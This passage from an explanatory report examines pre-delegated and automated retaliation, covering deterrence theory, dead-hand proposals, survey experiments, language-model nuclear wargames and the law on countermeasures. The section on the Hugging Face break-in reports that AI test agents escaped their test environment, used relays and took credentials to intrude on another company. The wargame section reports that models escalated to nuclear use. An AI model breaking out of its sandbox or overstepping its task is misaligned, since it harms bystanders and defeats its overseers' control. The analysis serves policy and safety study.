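Pre-delegation also may not provide the full benefit of commitment in the model, where the defender carries out her policy even when she would rather not. An officer with advance authority is allowed to retaliate but not required to, and he may hesitate for the same reasons the leader would. An automatic system is closer to the model's commitment, but it would need to distinguish strong evidence from weak as reliably as the model assumes.

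### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline, mostly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, shows how slowly even cooperative companies can identify an attacker:

- **11–13 July:** The agents compromise part of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the break-in.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder has affected OpenAI's own data.
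- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd behaviour in one of its cybersecurity tests. Nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirms that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account had turned up in its own investigation. OpenAI concludes that its test agents were the likely cause.
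- **21 July:** OpenAI announces this publicly.

For three days, the company responsible for the attack thought it might be a victim. It took a week from the end of the break-in to recognise its own agents, although it had the best access to the evidence and no apparent reason to blame anyone else. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

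There is little independent evidence about the four days between disclosure and identification. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published an analysis in August, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis covers how the agents collaborated, not how the two companies identified them.

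An automatic counterstrike against OpenAI's agents would probably have hit a bystander first. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used one outside account as a relay and another to store data, and had passed requests through several public web services. One relay was an application that another company's customer was running on a cloud platform. A program that struck the immediate source of the traffic could have disabled that application or a web service with thousands of ordinary users. Such a strike would have failed Danks and Danks's attribution test, and the agents could have moved to another relay.

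A more capable program might have traced the attack to OpenAI's server. That was the right machine, but the program might easily have misidentified the attacker, since criminals or a foreign intelligence service could have hijacked a server at a well-known AI company. If its rules assigned each attack to the country where it started, it would have attributed this one to the United States.

Nobody at OpenAI or in any government had ordered the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve the test they had been given. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its investigation, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Baliga and colleagues model an attacker who weighs his potential gain against the risk of retaliation. OpenAI could not have weighed that risk in July, because it did not know it was attacking anyone.

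Hugging Face did not need to know where the agents came from to protect itself. It had detected the intrusion, stopped it and started to repair the damage before OpenAI told it.

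## Does retaliation fixed in advance deter attack or speed escalation?

A leader who fixes retaliation in advance gives up the chance to reconsider after an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that this could be an advantage, because nobody would want to carry out many threats of nuclear retaliation. A leader who responds to the invasion of an ally with nuclear weapons invites the destruction of his own country, and both sides know this beforehand. Schelling compared such a crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees him do it and has not already done the same.

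Schelling also described a less drastic method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too, but either can step closer to the edge, where one of them might slip. The other may then give way to avoid an accident. Pre-delegation can work like this even if nobody intends it to. Each officer with advance authority makes it more likely that a crisis will end in a launch the president never ordered, and an adversary who knows this has a reason to be careful.

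In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described an extreme form of commitment. His imagined "doomsday machine" was a computer that would set off enough bombs to kill everyone on earth if the Soviet Union did any of several forbidden things. Kahn accepted that the machine would be frightening and its threat hard to doubt. He rejected it because nobody could control it, so one mistake would kill everybody.

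Stanley Kubrick borrowed the machine for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, whose title character praises its "automated and irrevocable decision-making process which rules out human meddling". The war in the film begins when an American general orders an attack using authority delegated in advance, under an emergency plan meant for use if the president is dead or out of reach. The Soviet machine then responds even though both governments are trying to stop the attack.

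### An example with false alarms

A small example shows how a machine can deter every attack and still leave its owner worse off. An attacker can seize an ally of the defender. If nobody retaliates, the attacker gains 100 and the defender loses 100. If the defender retaliates with nuclear weapons, each side loses 1,000. When the chance of retaliation is *r*, the attacker can expect a gain of

100(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*.

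This is negative if *r* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

If the attacker thinks there is only a 5% chance that the defender's leaders would retaliate, he expects to gain 45, so he attacks whenever he gets the opportunity. Against a machine that is 99% likely to retaliate, he would expect to lose 989, so he never attacks.

If the attacker gets an opportunity in one year out of 50, the defender loses an average of 0.02 × (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000) = 2.9 a year by leaving the decision to the leaders. The machine reduces that loss to zero, but any false launch starts a nuclear war.

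| Who decides? | Chance of an attack in a year | Chance of nuclear war in a year | Defender's average loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 2% | 0.1% | 2.9 |
| A machine that never launches by mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A machine with one false launch in 1,000 years | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| A machine with one false launch in 200 years | 0 | 0.5% | 5 |

The machine is the better choice only if it launches by mistake less than about once in 345 years. (The table assumes that the leaders recognise every false alarm. If they missed one in a hundred of those in the last row, their figure would rise only to 2.95.) An engineer would need about a thousand years of operation without a false launch to be 95% confident that the machine met this standard. Simulated attacks could speed up testing but would cover only faults that somebody had thought of. American commanders received two serious false alarms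 in the seven months after the start of November 1979.

The machine also makes retaliation far more certain than the defender needs. If the attacker thought the leaders were 10% likely to retaliate, he would expect a net loss of 10 and would not attack. The defender could therefore deter him and still have people check the alarm. An attacker with more to gain would be harder to deter. If the ally were worth 1,000 to him, he would have to think retaliation was more than 50% likely.

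Like Perimeter, the machine deters only an attacker who knows about it and believes that it works. Otherwise, the defender bears the whole risk of a false launch without deterring the attacker.

### Do people believe a machine's threat?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when a machine would carry it out. The final version of their study, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), appeared in *International Organization*. Horowitz is the former official who presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

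People in Britain were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched the system on.

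The first group, in September 2023, was 800 members of the public, split about evenly between the two versions. For a second group of about 1,060 in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a blunt sentence about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which made the versions more alike. In October 2024, they gave 117 members of Parliament both versions in random order.

| Group | Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat | Support for defying the threat | Estimated chance of an accidental launch |
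|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with the machine | Lower with the machine: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher with the machine |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher with the machine | No clear difference | Higher with the machine |
| 117 MPs | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower with the machine | No clear difference: 28.2% against 26.3% |

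Automation made the MPs more willing to back down but did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely, which is puzzling. The nine-point difference amounts to ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would turn up by chance about 2% of the time, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence in a group this small.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for giving way to a machine that nobody could reason with. If the second explanation is right, automation gave the MPs an excuse to give way, and automation would work best on politicians who were already looking for such an excuse.

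Making the threat explicit changed the MPs' beliefs more than automating it did. In the 2025 version of the study, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after a vague warning from Putin, 38.5% after an explicit threat that he controlled, and 39.1% after an automated one. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article for general readers, describes the automated threats as more credible, which was true for the public but not for the MPs.

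The survey left out most of what makes a real crisis difficult. The respondents knew for certain that the machine was on, whereas a prime minister would have to work out whether Putin had built it, whether it worked and whether he could secretly override it. They also answered only once, on their own, and could not issue a counter-threat, offer a deal or consult the Americans. Few of the MPs will ever be present when a prime minister makes such a decision.

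The Estonian scenario also involved an invader who uses nuclear threats to keep others from interfering. People doubt such threats because carrying them out would be close to suicide. They have less reason to doubt that a country would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own cities, so a machine like the Soviet Perimeter would probably add less credibility to that threat than the scenario suggests.

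### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal for automatic American retaliation, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), is mostly about how little time a president would have to respond to an attack. Lowther and McGiffin observed that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, whereas a missile from a submarine takes about 15 minutes. They feared that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president six minutes at most, or would destroy the command system before he knew of the attack.

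Their solution was for the president to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, choose among the responses he had approved, and send the order. They emphasised that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would assess the incoming threat itself. The president would therefore be delegating the judgement of what had happened as well as the power to respond.

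Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could put missiles on trucks and trains so that more would survive a first strike. It could improve its intelligence and attack first if an enemy seemed about to strike. Or it could station its own fast weapons close to its rivals to frighten them into arms control. They left out Eisenhower's solution of giving senior officers advance authority. They were also less committed to the machine than their title suggests. They called AI's failures "numerous", pointed out that a learning system would have no nuclear wars to learn from, and wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, not whether the country built such a system.

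The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) noted "eerie similarities" between Lowther and McGiffin's proposal and the Soviet system. A reply in War on the Rocks, which had published the proposal, called it "a recipe for disaster" and accused them of exaggerating both the threat and the usefulness of future automated systems. Schwartz and Horowitz list other common objections: attackers could hack the system, its designers might not understand why it made a decision, and officers might trust it too much to question it.

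Hidden submarines can wait for an order, so a state needs to respond within six minutes only with weapons that the enemy might destroy first. Lowther and McGiffin's stronger argument is that an attack could leave the command system confused or paralysed, so that no order goes out. But Perimeter dealt with that danger by waiting for physical evidence of nuclear explosions. A system that acts on its assessment of incoming weapons doesn't wait for that evidence, so it is much more vulnerable to false alarms.

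They restated their case five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing China's and North Korea's growing arsenals and Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine and suspension of the New START arms treaty. These developments are good reasons to worry about an attack, but they do not improve a machine's ability to recognise one.

### When both sides have automated

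An automated system that deters an attack in peacetime might still make a crisis worse once shooting has begun. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", a military version of the chain reactions that Danks and Danks warned of in cyberspace. The usual comparison is with the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value within minutes, although a bombed city would not recover as the market did.

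*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which the players' forces relied heavily on AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, much as Schelling's driver throws away his steering wheel. This signal is harder to send than the driver's, because an opponent can't see a software setting and its owner would have to find a way to prove it. DefenceTalk, a defence news site, summarises a related point from the study, that deterrence used to be mostly about people trying to understand other people and now there is more to understand. One wargame is limited evidence, and Wong and colleagues recommended running more at both the operational and the strategic level.

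### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since tried replacing the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes GPT-4's explanation for using nuclear weapons in one of these early games: "We have it! Let's use it." (That was a raw version of GPT-4, without the training that makes a chatbot more cautious.)

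Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose actions from a 30-step version of Kahn's "escalation ladder", which ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither could see the other's move before choosing.

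At least one player used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games in Payne's tournament. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), which argues that the subject distracts from more realistic dangers, describes the models as having "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The figure counts games, some of which lasted 40 turns, but this wording makes it sound as if nearly every decision was nuclear. The tournament had no human players, so it cannot show directly that the models were more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

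Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, including threats, and after 18% of moves at the level of tactical nuclear use. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Payne's result is weaker evidence against Schelling than it appears, because Payne did not test the kind of commitment Schelling described. Every player could change its decision on every turn, and none could bind itself to retaliate before the game began. A closer test would let one side bind itself in advance and tell the other side that it had.

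Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played a copy of itself, the two sides were highly credible to each other, and they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished the game on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible to each other, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which had little credibility, went nuclear on the first turn. Differences between the models seem to matter more than credibility, though each pair played only one game.

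The scenarios encouraged aggression. Payne calls them deliberately artificial, with stylised forces and game-like conditions for victory. Some instructions to players included the line "this opportunity may not come again". One of the two leaders had a reputation for being unpredictable, so Gemini was partly following its instructions when it acted like a madman in that role.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the games. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, an expiry date is normally a safeguard on delegated authority, and these games suggest that an AI agent might treat the last hours before it as a final chance to avoid defeat.

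Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. In one, GPT-5.2, with time running out, chose several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The simulation turned them into all-out nuclear war. An opponent whose retaliation was fixed in advance would have responded to the all-out attack it detected, even though GPT-5.2 had chosen only tactical strikes.

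## What do law and international commitments require?

A state that fixes its response in advance must still obey the law when it carries the response out. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and Article 51 contains the exception on which most advance orders would rely. A state may defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". It must report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Article 51 therefore has a trigger, a duty to report and a lapse, much like the order to the ship's captain. (The lapse seldom takes effect, because any of the five permanent members can veto the resolution that would bring it about.)

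Customary international law adds two conditions that the UN Charter does not mention. Force must be *necessary*, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack, and *proportionate*, which most lawyers take to mean no greater than the defence requires. A defender may therefore sometimes use more force than the attacker did, but may not use any once the attack is over.

A state that uses force to punish an attacker commits an armed reprisal, which the UN General Assembly declared unlawful in 1970. Retaliation is therefore not a legal ground for using force, although Eisenhower's Instructions used the word freely. A lawyer defending a nuclear response would have to argue that it would stop further attacks. That argument is difficult to make for the British letters of last resort, because as a submarine commander listens for days, he becomes surer that his government is gone, but it becomes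 harder to claim that his missiles would stop further attacks. Governments can reply that a war continues until the enemy gives up and that a state need not justify each shot separately, an argument that is much stronger if the enemy is still firing.

In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, could not conclude whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful or unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court also held that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it is an unlawful threat. A government that publicises its deterrent therefore has a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to care about the orders behind it. The American plan that Clifford changed in 1968 could not have met the test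 in every case, since it included a full nuclear strike on China even if only the Soviet Union had attacked.

### What can a leader judge before the attack?

| Requirement | What a leader can settle beforehand | What has to wait for the event |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | How much violence counts as one | Whether it has happened |
| Necessity | Which milder steps to try first, and for how long | Whether they have failed |
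| Proportionality | Upper limits on weapons and targets | How much force would stop this attack |
| No reprisal | A ban on firing once the attack is over | Whether it is over |
| The right target state | What evidence the delegate must have | What the evidence shows |

Interception raises few of these questions, but a counterstrike order leaves most of them to the delegate.

States disagree even about what counts as an armed attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force qualify, and that a "mere frontier incident" does not. The United States has long rejected this distinction and claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force. Allies that have signed a joint plan for responding to limited provocations, such as South Korea and the United States, could therefore still disagree about which provocations justify an armed response.

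Some lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to begin. They rely on an 1841 letter by Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Pre-delegation fits this test fairly well, because if nobody can deliberate during the emergency, somebody has to do it beforehand. But General LeMay's plan to destroy Soviet planes while they were still massing on the ground fits it badly, since a president might still have had time to contact Moscow.

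### An ally's request and proof of who attacked

In the Nicaragua case, the United States argued that it had been defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The Court ruled that the victim must ask for help and must itself consider that it has been attacked, a judgment the helper cannot make for it. El Salvador made its formal request in August 1984, long after American operations against Nicaragua had begun, and the Court counted the delay against the American claim.

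Lawyers disagree about whether a state can use a treaty to request help before it is attacked. A treaty can promise help and name the officials who may ask for it, but only the state itself can judge that it has been attacked, and it must do so at the time. An attack that cuts off the state's leaders might therefore prevent the request that would make the help lawful. Allies who fear this could at least agree on who may ask if the head of government cannot.

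The ICJ addressed proof of responsibility for an attack in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker flying the American flag, and three days later the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf. The following April a mine damaged an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and the Navy attacked more platforms. Iran denied responsibility for both the missile and the mine.

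The Court held that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible. It found the evidence on the missile insufficient. As for the mine, the United States showed that other mines moored in the same area had serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since Iraq was also laying mines during its war with Iran. Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised the Court for never stating how much proof would have been enough.

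The judges also looked at how the Navy had chosen its targets. The United States had not complained to Iran beforehand about military activity on the platforms, and one of them was a "target of opportunity" that nobody had identified in advance. Both facts made it harder to believe that attacking them had been necessary. (Iran won the argument over self-defence but got no compensation, because it could not show that the attacks had breached its trade treaty with the United States.)

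The ruling came sixteen years after the first attack, so it is of little help to a country struck by mistake. But it gives whoever writes an advance order a reason to specify the evidence required as well as the target, and to make the delegate keep a record of that evidence. The recordings from the *Vincennes* show that a machine may keep a more accurate record than a frightened crew.

### Responses below armed force

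Most cyberattacks do too little damage to count as armed attacks, so the victim state cannot lawfully respond with force. It can still take *countermeasures*, acts that would normally break its obligations to another state but become lawful because that state broke the law first. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as binding custom.

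- The target state must have committed a wrong against the state that responds.
- The aim must be to make it stop or repair the damage, not to punish it.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force.
- The victim must first call on the other state to stop, and give notice of what it intends to do, but it may skip the notice if it has to act urgently to protect its rights.
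- The effects should be reversible as far as possible, and the measures must end when the wrong does.

A state that misjudges whether the conditions for a countermeasure are met acts at its own risk. If it disables a foreign government's server after wrongly blaming that government for an attack, its good faith does not make the act a lawful countermeasure. An automated system can meet the reversibility requirement quite easily, by suspending a process instead of deleting it, and it can send the required notice. It is much harder for the system to establish a prior wrong, which depends on knowing that a state was behind the attack.

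In the case of the hijacked hospital server, there may be no such state. Discarding the server's traffic needs no legal excuse, since a country may refuse data it does not want, but breaking into the server does. If criminals control it, the victim would have to show that the hospital's government wrongly failed to stop them, or plead *necessity*, which requires a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and no other way to avert it. Feaver and Geers's advice to ask the foreign authorities first therefore makes legal sense, because a refusal may itself be the wrongful failure the victim has to show.

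Governments disagree about how often they need any of these excuses. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he could find no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on coercive intervention. On that view, a mild intrusion into a foreign server may break no rule. He also said Britain does not always have to give notice before taking countermeasures. France took the opposite view on sovereignty a year later. National laws cannot settle the dispute because section 1642 and Japan's 2025 laws determine who may act for each government, not whether an intrusion violates the rights of the country where the server is located.

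#### May an ally take countermeasures for the victim?

Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued in 2019 that states may take countermeasures in support of an injured state even if they have not been injured themselves. Estonia had suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, and a small state can do little alone. Supporters add that it would be strange if an ally could bomb an attacker in collective self-defence but could not switch off its server after a lesser attack. They also cite the many governments that froze Russian central bank assets in 2022, although Russia had not invaded them.

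In 2019 France rejected the idea that states may take countermeasures on behalf of an injured ally, and in 2022 Canada found that too few states had accepted it to make it law. Opponents fear that powerful countries would appoint themselves enforcers, and that a whole alliance would respond on the basis of one doubtful attribution. They can cite the Nicaragua judgment, in which the International Court of Justice held that the wrongs alleged against Nicaragua could justify countermeasures only by their victims, not by the United States. Supporters can answer that the Court was mainly concerned with an intervention that used force. The International Law Commission deliberately left the question open.

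An ally can avoid most of this dispute by giving the victim intelligence or tools for its own countermeasures, though some lawyers doubt that even this is lawful. A plan written today would be legally safer if the victim's government gave the order and the ally only assisted. But that would be slower, and it would not protect a victim that had no working government.

### Can a machine take a state to war?

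Most legal writing on military AI concerns how weapons behave once a war has begun. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, introduce a special issue of 13 research articles about the decision to start one. They distinguish decision-support systems, which advise leaders who still make the final choice, from automated self-defence, in which a machine could in effect begin a war. Their examples of automated self-defence are uncrewed aircraft or submarines that react to each other, and automatic responses to cyberattacks.

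Erskine and Miller worry mainly that leaders will hand over decisions to software because it seems to reason. Leaders may come to treat its output as considered judgement, and later blame the machine. Erskine and Miller attribute this partly to language models, which they describe as only predicting the next symbol. That description is rather sweeping, but their warning does not depend on it, since the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a program that followed fixed rules and that nobody could have mistaken for a person.

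Michael Schmitt, an American law professor who directed the expert group behind the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber operations, is less troubled by autonomy itself. His *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020) applies the ordinary rules to autonomous cyber operations, so legality depends mainly on what an operation does, not on whether software chose the steps. In 2013 he and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that people could set beforehand how much civilian harm an autonomous weapon may cause, as long as they set the limit cautiously. That is plausible for a single type of target on a known battlefield, but much less so for code that moves through networks its owner has never seen.

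Peter Margulies, another American law professor, focuses more on what happens after a commander activates the system. His *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable* (2017) proposes a duty of "dynamic diligence" that requires trained people to keep reassessing the system and to be able to adjust its limits on time, distance and expected civilian harm. He wrote about weapons, but the duty would suit cyber tools at least as well. It would also rule out an order that a leader signs once and nobody reviews again.

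Philosophers have asked whether automated defence could meet the older moral tests for a just war. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, answers an argument by Heather Roff that it could not be proportionate. Roff imagined a state whose first line of defence consists of autonomous weapons. An invader's first blows would destroy only machines, and killing people over damaged property would be wrong. Phillips replies that the state is defending its territory, not the machines. Roff also argued that such weapons would increase hatred and start an arms race, so that later rounds of fighting would outweigh the good of the first. Phillips answers that any unequal fight breeds resentment, and expects oversight in stable democracies to prevent most abuses. (He is too hopeful there, considering how few officials saw Eisenhower's Instructions.)

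According to Phillips, it is harder to satisfy the principle that a proper authority must decide to go to war. If a state leaves autonomous weapons on guard unsupervised in peacetime and they open fire, it is unclear who made that decision. Pre-delegation offers a partial answer, because a government that has defined the trigger, the enemy and the targets has already made most of the decision itself. It has made hardly any of the decision if it has only told a machine to respond to "threats".

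### Who answers when a delegate goes too far?

A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Araghchi said the drone strikes on Oman were "not our choice", but under this rule that would not have been a legal defence for Iran. The rule also removes an incentive to write vague orders and blame the unit afterwards.

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had launched missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for an incoming missile. According to Iran's own investigators, the operator could not reach his command centre and fired without the approval he needed. All 176 people aboard died. The government admitted the error three days later, and Iran remained responsible even though the operator had broken the rules.

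The same principle covers machines, which have no legal personality. If an automatic gun destroys a neighbour's aircraft, the state that switched it on is responsible, even if the software was at fault. States often pay compensation without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air 655.

It is harder to hold an individual responsible. International criminal law can punish a commander who knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop them. But a malfunction is not a crime, and the official who approved the rule, the engineer who wrote it and the officer who switched it on may each have acted reasonably. Margulies's duty of diligence is meant to close this gap by putting the commander at fault if nobody checks the machine.

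An ally is usually responsible for its own actions. If South Korea exceeded the 2013 plan, it would be responsible for its own strike. The United States might also be responsible for its help if it knew what the help was for. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ set a demanding test for holding a state responsible for the actions of groups outside its government. The United States had trained, armed and paid the Contra rebels, but the Court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. Margulies argued in *Sovereignty and Cyber Attacks* (2013) that this test makes it too easy for states to avoid responsibility for cyber attacks. He proposed that a state which funds and equips hackers should have to prove that it did not control them.

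The American programme of August 2026 for private companies would be an easier case, because the government could hardly deny responsibility for operations its officials had approved. It could more plausibly argue that a company had exceeded its instructions. The foreign owner of a wrecked server would then have to show how much control the officials had.

### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

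In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point, but that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The statement is a political promise that does not define control, provide a way to check compliance or set any consequence for breaking it.

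A month later, Congress put a similar principle into the defence authorisation act for 2025. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, American policy is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include checks on whether an order is genuine and "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section is enacted law, but it contains no prohibition or penalty.

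The wording also protects less than it seems to, because it requires people to take part in carrying out a president's decision but doesn't specify how or how far in advance he must make it. If crews still had to turn the launch keys, a determined lawyer could argue that even Lowther and McGiffin's American "dead hand" satisfied section 1638, although the policy's purpose suggests otherwise.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. Such a resolution does not bind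 states.

Six of those nine have nuclear weapons, or in Israel's case are widely believed to have them. Their votes do not prove that they want machines to launch missiles, because the resolution covers the whole network, including sensors and communications. Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The American military already uses AI in parts of its nuclear work. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission.

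The Association's director, Daryl Kimball, warns that the speed of such tools may weaken human oversight of both the war plans and the final decision.

Later statements have added few binding commitments. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relies on his account and on a Chinese report that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. Neither government is known to have published a joint text, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as "major".

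The same day, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). None of the four points listed in HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* concerns AI. At a meeting in early December, 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged the nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals under full human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

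| Commitment | What must stay under human control | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody in law; two leaders made a political promise |
| Section 1638, 2024 | The steps that carry out a president's decision | The US government, as a statement of policy |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Nobody in law |
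| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026 | "Major military actions" | Nobody in law; no joint text is known |

The four commitments cover delegation to machines but not to other people. They all require a human, but none requires that human to be a president. Eisenhower's generals would have met this requirement, and so, arguably, would the three officers in the Perimeter bunker.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

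States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The UN General Assembly asked the parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN preparatory meeting.

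The parties held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and the proposal failed.

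The parties instead gave the expert group two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the parties would decide at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and cited a recent UN committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

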